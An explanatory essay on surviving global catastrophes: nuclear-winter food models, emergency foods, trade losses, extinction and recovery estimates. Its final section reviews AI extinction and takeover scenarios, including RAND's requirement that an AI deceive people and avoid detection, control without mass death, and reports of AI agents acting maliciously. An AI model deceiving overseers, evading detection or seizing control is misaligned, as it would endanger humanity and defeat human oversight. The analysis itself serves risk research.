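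These uncertainties multiply, because the soot that reaches the stratosphere equals the fuel burnt, times the share that turns into soot, times the share of that soot that rises high enough. Suppose a study estimates 16 million tonnes, and each of the three numbers could be half or twice as large. The true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 128 million tonnes, and the effects could range from a poor harvest to billions of deaths. The larger figures in the table are best read as what would happen if that much soot reached the stratosphere, and how likely that is remains unknown.

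### Emergency foods

The engineer David Denkenberger has argued for more than a decade that people could survive even the worst of these winters by producing food in other ways. He co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that has done much of the research on the subject. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) combines the proposals in one model of the 150-million-tonne winter.

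The model starts from the slack in today's food system. The world produces about 5,600 calories of food crops and other primary food per person per day. Animals eat about 2,000 of these and biofuels take about 800, while a person needs around 2,100. The researchers added measures one after another and calculated what share of people could get 2,100 calories in the worst month:

| Measures, each added to those above | No food trade | Trade continues |
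|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste; most feed and biofuel crops go to people within a year | 29% | 52% |
| Governments ration stored food over the coldest years | 37% | – |
| People always come before animals and biofuels | 51% | 69% |
| Emergency foods | 68% | 109% |

The last figure equals about 2,290 calories a day for everyone on Earth. The emergency foods are:

- potatoes, sugar beet, wheat and rapeseed, which tolerate cold, planted in the tropics
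- crops in cheap plastic greenhouses
- seaweed, up to a tenth of the diet because it contains so much iodine
- sugar that converted paper mills make from wood and other plant fibre
- protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, based on earlier work led by Juan García Martínez

These foods add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 with it. Countries with long coastlines could grow more seaweed than their people could eat, and countries with many paper mills could make surplus sugar, but other countries would benefit only if these surpluses could be exported. Some countries would also run out of food before the new supplies arrived. In the model, this happens in Nigeria, which has small stocks and a late harvest.

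Rivers and colleagues acknowledge that their results are a best case. Their program searches for the plan that leaves the fewest people hungry over ten years, which in effect means planning with advance knowledge of how long the winter will last. A real government would have to decide how much grain to hold back without that knowledge. Rivers and colleagues also assume that banks, power grids and trade in fertiliser and machinery keep working after a war with 4,400 nuclear explosions, and that someone has already spent $30–300 million on plans and pilot plants.

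### Has anyone built anything that fast?

Some of these measures have good precedents, such as Britain's wartime rationing. Denmark, which lost its imported animal feed in 1917, slaughtered most of its pigs and gave people the grain and potatoes the pigs would have eaten. The new foods would have to grow far faster than anything comparable has:

| Food | What the model requires | Experience so far |
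|---|---|---|
| Seaweed | 2,100 km² of new farms a day | Farms of one suitable species off southern China grew to 15 km² in 11 years |
| Greenhouses | 190 million hectares within about three years | About 1.3 million hectares worldwide in 2019 |
| Sugar from plant fibre | Conversion of two-thirds of the world's paper mills, starting after two months | A few wood-sugar plants in wartime Germany |
| Protein from natural gas | New factories on most continents within three years | One of the largest plants, in China, has a planned output of 20,000 tonnes a year, enough energy for about 100,000 people |

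The seaweed farms alone would need about 300 times as much synthetic rope as factories made in 2016. By comparison, China's mask output rose twelvefold in February 2020.

The foods may still be possible. Seaweed farms are simple, and a government facing mass starvation would spend more on them than any investor has. The single-author report *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that the United States could probably build enough gas-protein factories to feed itself before its stocks ran out, even without warning and at the worst time of year. But few countries have that much gas and industry. In the model, if only rationing and diverting feed and fuel crops worked, almost a third of humanity would go without food in the worst winter even with free trade, and about half would without free trade.

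### How trade would shrink

Both Xia's team and Rivers's treat trade as either stopping or continuing. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, examined partial losses. They took 2022 trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans and cut each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. With 37 million tonnes of soot, most countries would lose at least half of their imports, because the biggest exporters, such as the United States, Canada and Russia, lie far enough north to lose most of their crops. Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left. Rice trade would fall less because India, the main exporter, would stay fairly warm.

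Even these losses are probably underestimates, because the model assumes that a country's exports fall only in proportion to its harvest. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes, eats 70 and exports 30, and its harvest then falls by 30%. In the model, it exports 21 tonnes and keeps 49. A government that fed its own people first would keep all 70 and export nothing. Jehn and colleagues therefore call their result the least disruption to expect unless new foods make up for the lost harvests.

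The model also assumes that trading partners stay the same, whereas real buyers look for new suppliers. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) argues that this assumption exaggerates losses, but also that one country's efforts to protect itself can pass the shortage on to others.

### Losing electricity and industry

A catastrophe could also destroy the systems that make fertiliser, pesticides and fuel without changing the climate. A solar storm, a cyberattack, a very deadly pandemic or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which damage electronics over a wide area, could do this by shutting down power grids. Large transformers are often custom-made and take one to two years to replace.

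Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how harvests would change if farmers lost industrial inputs. They divided the world's farmland into small squares and measured how yields vary with nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then lowered these inputs in the model. In the first year, farmers have enough diesel but only about an eighth of the usual nitrogen fertiliser. After that, they have only manure, draught animals and irrigation that needs no powered pumps.

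| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75%, while most African countries, whose farmers use fewer industrial inputs, would lose much less.

The method assumes that a farm that loses its tractors and fertiliser will perform like one that never had them. This is doubtful because farmers who already work without machines own oxen and know how to use them, whereas an Iowa maize grower has neither the animals nor the skills. The study also left out modern seed varieties for lack of data. Both problems suggest that the real losses would be larger than estimated. The model also makes the odd prediction that rice yields would rise by more than 10% if farmers stopped using pesticides, which shows that its correlations are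 an imperfect guide to cause and effect.

Still, losing half the harvest is much less than losing 90%. Rivers and colleagues calculate that the world's primary food amounts to 191% of minimum needs after normal waste. If all of it fell by the percentages in the last column, about 100% to 125% of minimum needs would remain, which is just enough if people ate nearly all of it themselves. But most people live in cities, and Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport still works. Without lorries and fuel, people in a city could starve even if there were grain a few hundred kilometres away.

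### Island refuges

Some places might still be able to feed themselves if the world as a whole could not. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two public health researchers in New Zealand, looked for islands that could produce enough food for their people through a severe nuclear winter, then compared them on energy, manufacturing, government and other sources of resilience. In their 2023 study, Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu did best. The surrounding ocean keeps islands warmer, and the southern ones are far from the likely targets.

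Wilson, Boyd and a colleague calculated that New Zealand's main food exports contain 3.9 times the calories its people eat, and would still contain about 1.5 times as many after a 61% fall in production. But the country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel, and it cannot make many of the parts its machines need. Boyd and Wilson warn that failures in fuel supply or machinery could cause society to break down quickly, even with plenty of food.

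The largest islands might also attract refugees, as Xia and colleagues point out for Australia and New Zealand. Nobody has modelled how many refugees could reach these islands, or whether the islanders would let them in.

### Simulating society as well as harvests

Food models can show whether enough calories could exist for people to survive, but researchers choose how people respond before they run the model. The results therefore can't show whether governments would keep trading, ration fairly or convert paper mills to food production in time. The National Academies committee put human decisions among the largest uncertainties in the sequence from explosion to famine.

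In *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability*, Patry, Morel and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate collapse using a simple model of a pre-industrial society that lives off a renewable resource. They then added random shocks. Small shocks changed little, and the society's fate depended mainly on how fast it used up the resource. But the shocks came every year and were as likely to add people as to remove them, so they resemble good and bad seasons more than one enormous disaster.

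*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible civilisations over 1,000 years. A civilisation in the model uses up a stock of resources, collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant, and then restarts with part of the stock. The "Wild West" civilisation starts with 700 units and uses 1.5 a year, so unless a disaster comes first, it collapses after about 467 years. It then lies dormant for 70 years and restarts with 70 units, which last about another 47 years. The "Golden Age" civilisation never collapses, because the researchers set both its resource use and its risk of disaster to zero. They state that they did not derive the values for collapse and recovery from observation.

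## Estimates of survival and recovery after extreme loss of life

Food models can estimate how many people would starve, but not what would happen to the survivors. If a catastrophe killed nearly everyone, each survivor would have plenty of land and stored food, but there would be few specialists and little outside help. No model covers all of this, so researchers combine rough arithmetic with judgement.

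The most detailed estimates come from two analyses Luisa Rodriguez wrote for the Forethought Foundation, a research organisation concerned with humanity's long-term future. In the first, she estimates the chance that humanity would go extinct within about a generation of a collapse in which nearly all the world's governments and its systems for food, water, power and transport failed for more than six months. She calls the work a first step, and spent at most ten hours on any one part of it.

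### Three catastrophes

| Share who die at first | Survivors | Example | People left after the following years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | A pandemic that leaves buildings and the climate unharmed | 10–100 million | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | A nuclear war followed by nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely (1–10%) |
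| 99.99% | 800,000 | A war with nuclear and biological weapons | Probably tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects people to fight over shops and grain stores until the supplies were enough for those still alive. One commenter on her article strongly disagreed, arguing that half the population would need only half the food, and that half the workforce could run the best half of the farms, oil wells and water plants. A commenter from ALLFED, the emergency-food group, replied that many essential workers would stay at home if a pandemic seemed likely to kill half of humanity, and that the army could not replace them. COVID-19 was too mild to settle this disagreement.

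Her argument about nuclear war depends on the damage being uneven. She expects farming to remain possible in parts of the southern hemisphere until the cold eases. She scales down a 1983 estimate to fit today's smaller arsenals and calculates that fallout could be lethal across up to 7.5% of the northern hemisphere's land. David Denkenberger, whom she cites in support, commented that he does not expect extinction but thinks its probability is not negligible.

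### Leftover supplies

Survivors could live for a while on the supplies that were left. Rodriguez calls this time the *grace period*, a term from *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's book on how to rebuild technology after a collapse. People who had never farmed could use it to learn how. Its length depends on how many people share the supplies, which she thinks would last 4 billion people between several months and a year. Enough food to feed 4 billion people for six months would feed 800,000 for 2,500 years, so in the third case most of it would rot before anyone could eat it.

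She describes her sources for these figures as particularly poor, and commenters found errors in both directions. She left out livestock, although the world's billion or so cattle alone would provide an enormous amount of food. But grain stocks are much smaller just before the northern harvest than at the end of the year. She assumes petrol stays usable for about five years, while one commenter said it lasts three to six months.

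### How few people are enough

A *minimum viable population* is the smallest population that is likely to last, given inbreeding, disasters and chance variation in births and deaths. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people, but she mainly considers inbreeding. She notes that about 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Those 350 lived among much larger populations with farms and markets, so they show that a small group can overcome inbreeding, but not that it can survive alone. Hamilton and Walker estimate that bad luck that affects the whole population can raise the number needed from 100 to 10,000, which suggests that Rodriguez's range is too low.

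Keeping an industrial economy going takes many more people. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), Zach Weinersmith, who has written a book about settling space, estimates that a Mars colony would need about a million people, perhaps far more, to survive without Earth. The lowest estimate he found was 100,000, which assumed major advances in robotics. Survivors on Earth would have air and soil, but they too would lose technologies that depend on thousands of specialists.

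Small groups might also find one another and merge. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land, each band would have about 1,900 square kilometres. That is a square 43 kilometres across, which people could cross on foot in two or three days. Real survivors would be spread less evenly, and mountains and seas would separate many of them. They might also avoid strangers for fear of infection, but Rodriguez thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all avoid one another for a whole generation.

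### The calculation with independent groups

Much of her confidence comes from the number of groups that would have to die out. If each of *n* groups has a probability *q* of dying out, independently of the others, the probability that all die out is *q<sup>n</sup>*. Suppose the 800,000 survivors form 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The probability of extinction is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000, it is 0.99<sup>80</sup>, or 45%. She thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for groups of that size.

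She acknowledges that the calculation understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked. A disease that persists in animals, or a climate in which nobody can grow food, could kill every group. If such a common cause has a probability *c*, the probability of extinction becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q<sup>n</sup>*

With *c* at 5%, the results are:

| Groups | Chance that each dies out | Extinction if fates are independent | Extinction with a 5% common cause |
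|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 of 100 people | 99% | Practically zero | 5% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 99% | 0.03% | 5% |
| 80 of 10,000 | 90% | 0.02% | 5% |
| 80 of 10,000 | 99% | 45% | 48% |

The common cause makes little difference in the last row, where the groups would probably all die anyway. In the other rows it accounts for almost all the risk. With 800 groups, it makes extinction more than 150 times as likely, and splitting the survivors into even more groups would not help. The risk therefore depends mainly on how likely a common cause is, which the calculation cannot be used to estimate.

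Uncertainty about how hard survival would be also raises the estimated risk of extinction. Suppose 800 groups remain after a catastrophe. There is a 90% chance that each group's risk of dying out is 99%, and a 10% chance that life is harder than anyone expected and the risk is 99.99%. In the harder case, there is a 92% chance that all 800 groups die out. The overall chance of extinction is then about 9%, even though no single event strikes every group.

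Rodriguez judges that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. This is close to the result for groups of 1,000 that each have an independent 99% risk of dying out, where the chance of extinction is 45% with 80 groups and 92% with eight. If the risk per group were 90%, it would be more likely than not that at least one of eight groups survived. Her estimate therefore implies either that each group has very poor odds or that the groups' fates are linked.

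Another commenter noticed a tension in the first case. Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of 10 million people would have a 99% chance of dying out, yet she expects violence and hunger to reduce 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. If only 50 million remained, almost 99% of the 4 billion would have died. Each group could still last if some of its members survived, but if whole groups lost the fight for food, a high chance of a group dying out would be less implausible.

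### Stranded explorers and living farmers

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives reasons to doubt that survivors could learn to live off the land. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) he describes European explorers who died where local people lived well, among them Franklin's crew in the Arctic. Robert Burke and William Wills died in 1861 in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had plenty to eat. Burke and Wills ate nardoo, a fern that people can grind into flour, but did not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, and improperly prepared nardoo gradually depletes the body's vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Of the roughly 300 men of the Narváez expedition who marched inland in Florida in 1528, only four reached safety.

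These men were fit and well equipped, and Florida is rich in food. Like Franklin's crew, they died because they lacked local knowledge.

Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves where they live. If a catastrophe killed 99.99% of people everywhere, 100,000 to 200,000 of these farmers would survive. Other survivors would have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and books. She found that a best-selling survival handbook contained almost all the information that would have saved Henrich's explorers.

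Surviving farmers would be a better source of skills than handbooks. A handbook can explain how to find a seal's breathing hole in the ice, but a hungry beginner would still have to learn to do it. Farmers already have practical skills, though these suit particular crops and seasons. In a nuclear winter, a rice grower in the tropics might face frost for the first time and need seed from thousands of kilometres away. Maher and Baum suggest preparing by stockpiling food in places likely to have survivors, such as the highlands near the equator, and by building libraries or schools that can withstand a catastrophe.

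### How long it might take to regain industry

In 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez wrote her second analysis, on whether survivors' descendants would rebuild an industrial society. She posted the unfinished draft more than two years later, with a warning that parts were probably wrong. The draft assumes that people return entirely to hunting and gathering.

Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so she expects it to return quickly in a suitable climate. The industrial revolution is harder to judge because it happened only once. Some historians think that ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close. Others think it needed a rare combination, such as Britain's cheap coal, high wages and culture of invention. She assumes that the step from farming to industry takes 10,000 years on average, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then estimates how much faster or slower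 it would be after a collapse:

| Influence | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources and leftover equipment | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and ruins | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5–10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9–1 times |
| All multiplied together | About 3–90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years. The pessimistic version gives 1,000 to 33,000 years. Most of the acceleration comes from institutions and values, the influence she is least sure about. Without that influence, the best guess would be roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

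She estimates whether people would last that long by comparing recovery time with the risk of natural extinction. Her figures match a simple formula in which recovery comes first with probability *E* / (*E* + *T*), where *T* is the average number of years until recovery and *E* the average until natural extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the yearly risk of natural extinction for the whole genus *Homo* below 1 in 870,000. With *E* at 870,000 and *T* at 30,000, the chance of recovery is 97%, and her more optimistic assumptions raise it to 99.99%. With their most cautious limit for *Homo sapiens*, 1 in 14,000, the chance falls to 32%. That limit is an upper bound, so the true odds of recovery are probably much better, as long as people do not cause their own extinction first.

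*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn, 2024) estimates that recovery would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500: roughly 2,000 years to establish farming, 2,500 to develop complex pre-industrial states and 500 to industrialise. The estimate for developing states is the best supported because it comes from the histories of 23 regions in the Seshat database. The estimate for farming relies partly on how long ancient populations took to recover from downturns, which is a poor guide to how long people need to domesticate plants. All three figures cover only successful attempts, and Jehn is unsure whether industrialisation would succeed again.

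A commenter on Rodriguez's draft thought that 200 years would be enough for recovery, since people would already know that aircraft and electricity were possible. But people sometimes lose a technology that they can still see. Builders made little use of concrete for centuries after the fall of Rome, although the Pantheon was still standing. Books should help, and Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to fight in a nuclear war. Small groups may still lose skills learned mainly by practice, as the Polar Inuit did.

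A population could take longer to recover from a catastrophe than Luisa Rodriguez expects. In the podcast interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she says that a population could grow tenfold in about a century at the record rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 years at the rate of earlier farming societies. The second figure implies growth of almost 1% a year. For most of the history of farming, the world's population grew by less than 0.1% a year on average, and at 0.1% a tenfold increase takes 2,300 years. Survivors who understood hygiene and had empty land could increase their numbers much faster than that, but they would have to sustain that growth for centuries.

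### Depleted fossil fuels

The philosopher William MacAskill also expects recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), as summarised by the video channel A Happier World. He argues that if 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would still have machines, buildings, written knowledge and probably some engineers and chemists. His main worry is that if people burn the coal that is easy to reach, a later society might struggle to industrialise. He sees this as another reason to stop using coal now.

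Dartnell is more doubtful. He told 80,000 Hours that a new industrial society would have to develop along a different path because people have already extracted the most accessible oil and coal. In *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (Dartnell, 2015), he concludes that it would be difficult. Wind and water can generate electricity, but iron furnaces need very high temperatures, and he sees few good ways to reach them without burning fuel, though not necessarily fossil fuel.

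Charcoal is the obvious alternative, and Brazil still uses it to make some of its iron. The world today has about half a hectare of forest per person, but 80 million survivors would have about 50 hectares each. But wood is bulky, and cutting and moving it takes labour that a poor farming society can hardly spare.

Some coal is also still easy to reach. Rodriguez points to one surface mine in Wyoming that produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain in 1850. Toby Ord, another philosopher, argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that survivors would find abandoned mines easier to work than the untouched seams of the eighteenth century, and that reforging old railings is simpler than smelting ore. He adds that civilisation arose independently at least seven times. This is better evidence that cities and states would return than that industry would, because industry arose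 independently only once.

A shortage of fuel therefore seems more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it, at least after a first collapse. Rodriguez is less confident that enough fuel would remain after several collapses.

Agreement among these researchers should count for less than agreement among four independent studies, because Dartnell supervised both of Rodriguez's analyses, MacAskill advised on the project, and Rodriguez drew on conversations with Haydn Belfield, who also studies collapse. Rodriguez has become more pessimistic since she wrote the draft, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for far longer than a nuclear winter would.

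### A second catastrophe or a worse society

A slow recovery leaves more time for another catastrophe. If the chance of another collapse were 0.1% a year, a society that needed 1,000 years to recover would have a 63% chance of collapsing again before it did. Rodriguez excluded such later catastrophes from her first analysis, though she did consider whether survivors might use nuclear or biological weapons. She thought that people who could barely feed themselves would probably be unable to. A commenter replied that some groups might regain the ability to use old weapons before they had working courts, treaties or a stable balance of power. Groups might also fight out of revenge, or because each feared that the other would attack first, even when there was enough food for both.

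Recovery of technology would not guarantee a good society, since industry can also return under a brutal government. In a comment on A Happier World's video, Belfield summarised the conclusion of his chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). He considers both extinction after a collapse and a permanent failure to recover unlikely, though neither can be ruled out. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, because they could be much worse than today's. A group that survived by seizing food stores, for example, might pass on its form of rule along with its farming skills. Rodriguez's estimate that institutions and values would speed up recovery five to ten times assumes that useful ones survive.

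## Scenario studies and forecasts of extinction by AI

Estimates of recovery usually assume that the catastrophe ends. Some AI researchers fear one that would continue after the first deaths, because systems more capable than people would keep pursuing goals that conflict with human survival. Nothing like this has happened, so researchers describe how it might unfold or ask forecasters how likely it is. Both approaches depend heavily on how hard it would be to kill everyone.

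### The RAND study

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* for RAND, an American research organisation. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis, which would take only one convincing scenario.

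Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. A collapse that left survivors did not count. The team examined three threats that people often call existential:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched every warhead. The team found no plausible way for it to cause extinction.
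- The team could not tell whether a pandemic was a likely extinction threat, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves.
- Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable. Someone who deliberately heated the planet with much stronger greenhouse gases could make all of it uninhabitable, though the team was unsure what AI would contribute.

The RAND report calls the third scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). So the size and dispersal of the human population were clearly enough protection only against nuclear war and ordinary warming. The team also acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

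They conclude that an AI would need four things, and would fail without any one of them:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The fourth requirement gives isolated survivors much of their protection. Today's AI runs in data centres that need electricity, spare parts and repair crews. If an attack killed most of the people who provide these, the AI would probably stop working before it could search remote places for survivors. Robots that could do this work would remove that protection, however adaptable the survivors were. The first requirement is less of a barrier, because a person could give the AI the objective, as members of Aum Shinrikyo might have done if they had had such a system.

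Vermeer thinks it would be very hard for AI to cause extinction but "not absurd" to say that it could. He opposes halting AI development and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety.

### Control without mass death

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that an AI would not have to kill everyone to gain control. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, and the country then surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, and could order or pay people to help. The Observatory also objects that the RAND team considered only three methods, and that a more intelligent opponent might find others.

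The ratio excludes the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the five days of fighting, but including them hardly weakens the point. The conquest of the Americas was far deadlier, and there too, adaptation could not protect survivors from their rulers.

The RAND team could answer that they studied extinction, not conquest, and that most Dutch people survived the occupation. But control let the occupiers choose a group to kill, and they murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. A stronger reply is that an AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, and that the workers could resist or sabotage it. This would hold only while the AI needed them. An AI in control could have people build the machines that would replace them, so it would not need all four capabilities at the start. Allied armies also freed the Netherlands from outside, and humanity as a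 whole would have no such ally.

Vermeer has since helped study how a government might respond at an earlier stage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants acted as senior US security officials and recommended a response.

### An opponent that changes the environment

A more basic objection is that dispersal protects people only if some places stay habitable. AISafety.info, a website that explains the risks of AI, makes this argument in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* It accepts that a global nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that an AI might not bother to hunt down people in remote places. But a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, could expand its industry very quickly once it controlled the world. It might cover the land with factories and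 power plants, or heat the planet until nobody could live on it, killing people everywhere as a side effect.

A rough calculation shows why the speed of industrial growth matters. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If industry started at today's size and doubled its energy use every year, it would take about 13 years to give off heat as fast as the Earth absorbs it from the sun. At 3% growth a year, it would take almost three centuries. In both cases, the heat would make most of the Earth unlivable long before that point. The calculation assumes that the industry stays on Earth and that nothing else limits its growth.

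AISafety.info lists ways to avoid extinction by AI. People might never build a superintelligence, might give it goals that fit their own, or might stop it partway through. It might also care about people a little. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually control, so even a tiny concern for humans might be enough to save them. It might not be enough if the AI were in a hurry and considered a month's delay a serious loss. Human adaptability plays almost no part in this argument, because once an AI had uncontested control, survival would depend on its goals.

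### Collapse, extinction and disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent outcomes: the death of all humans, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and *disempowerment*, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but can never regain influence over their future. They argue that someone who predicts extinction, and not just a collapse, must also explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

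They express this as a sum:

total risk = *p* × (1 − *Q*) + *r*

Here *p* is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if one occurs, and *r* is the chance of reaching one of those outcomes without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment. If *p* is 10%, *Q* is 95% and *r* is zero, the total chance of a permanent outcome is 0.5%. If *r* is 3% instead, the total is 3.5%, and even perfect recovery from catastrophes would reduce it by only a seventh, to 3%.

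Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these numbers. Their formula mainly helps show the assumptions behind a forecast. For instance, better shelters and food stocks would raise *Q* but would not change *r*.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, as well as "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning and could earn money by persuading others.

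The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The overall figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The tournament used the usual thresholds for catastrophe (10% of humanity dead) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors). The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
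|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| All causes, superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

The teams often discussed human resilience. Many participants thought killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote peoples than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Others expected several armed forces to attack an AI while it was still trying to take over mines and factories. Participants who gave higher estimates replied that an AI might use methods nobody had thought of.

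Yet the last column suggests that doubts about whether AI could kill the final survivors explain little of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The AI experts' extinction forecast was about eight times the superforecasters'. Their catastrophe forecast was almost six times as high, but the implied share of catastrophes ending in extinction was only 1.4 times as high. The groups mainly disagreed about how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity. Resilience also affects that likelihood, because a society that responds in time can prevent a catastrophe. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough guide to what individuals believed.

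Even the superforecasters seem to have thought that dispersal protects people less from AI than from nuclear war. Their figures imply that an AI catastrophe would be almost ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction.

The exact numbers deserve little weight. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages. Experienced forecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but nobody knows by how much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

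The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated this kind of progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to doubt their AI forecasts, but it does not show how hard it would be to kill everyone.

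### Later forecasts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so these medians do not represent expert opinion.

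The organisers identified four main disagreements. Two concerned resilience, namely whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI and how well society would respond to the danger. The others were how soon AI would far exceed human abilities and how often it would develop dangerous goals. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents.

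The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their dispute is therefore about how long people will have to adapt.

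Individual researchers have given much higher estimates. One wrote in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, January 2026) that disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the criticism that such numbers are only gut feelings. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that AI systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control and would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. But it also reports that some AI agents, systems that act on their own, have already behaved maliciously without being told to.

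### A threat that responds to adaptation

When people adapt to most natural hazards, they can expect a measure that works once to keep working for some time. For example, plague bacteria can evolve, but they could not plan a way around the quarantine that Ragusa introduced.

Human enemies respond when a society adapts. After German managers scattered their factories to protect them from bombing, the Allies attacked the railways that connected the sites. An advanced AI might respond in the same way, but faster and in many places at once. It could also learn from public plans for refuges and emergency supplies.

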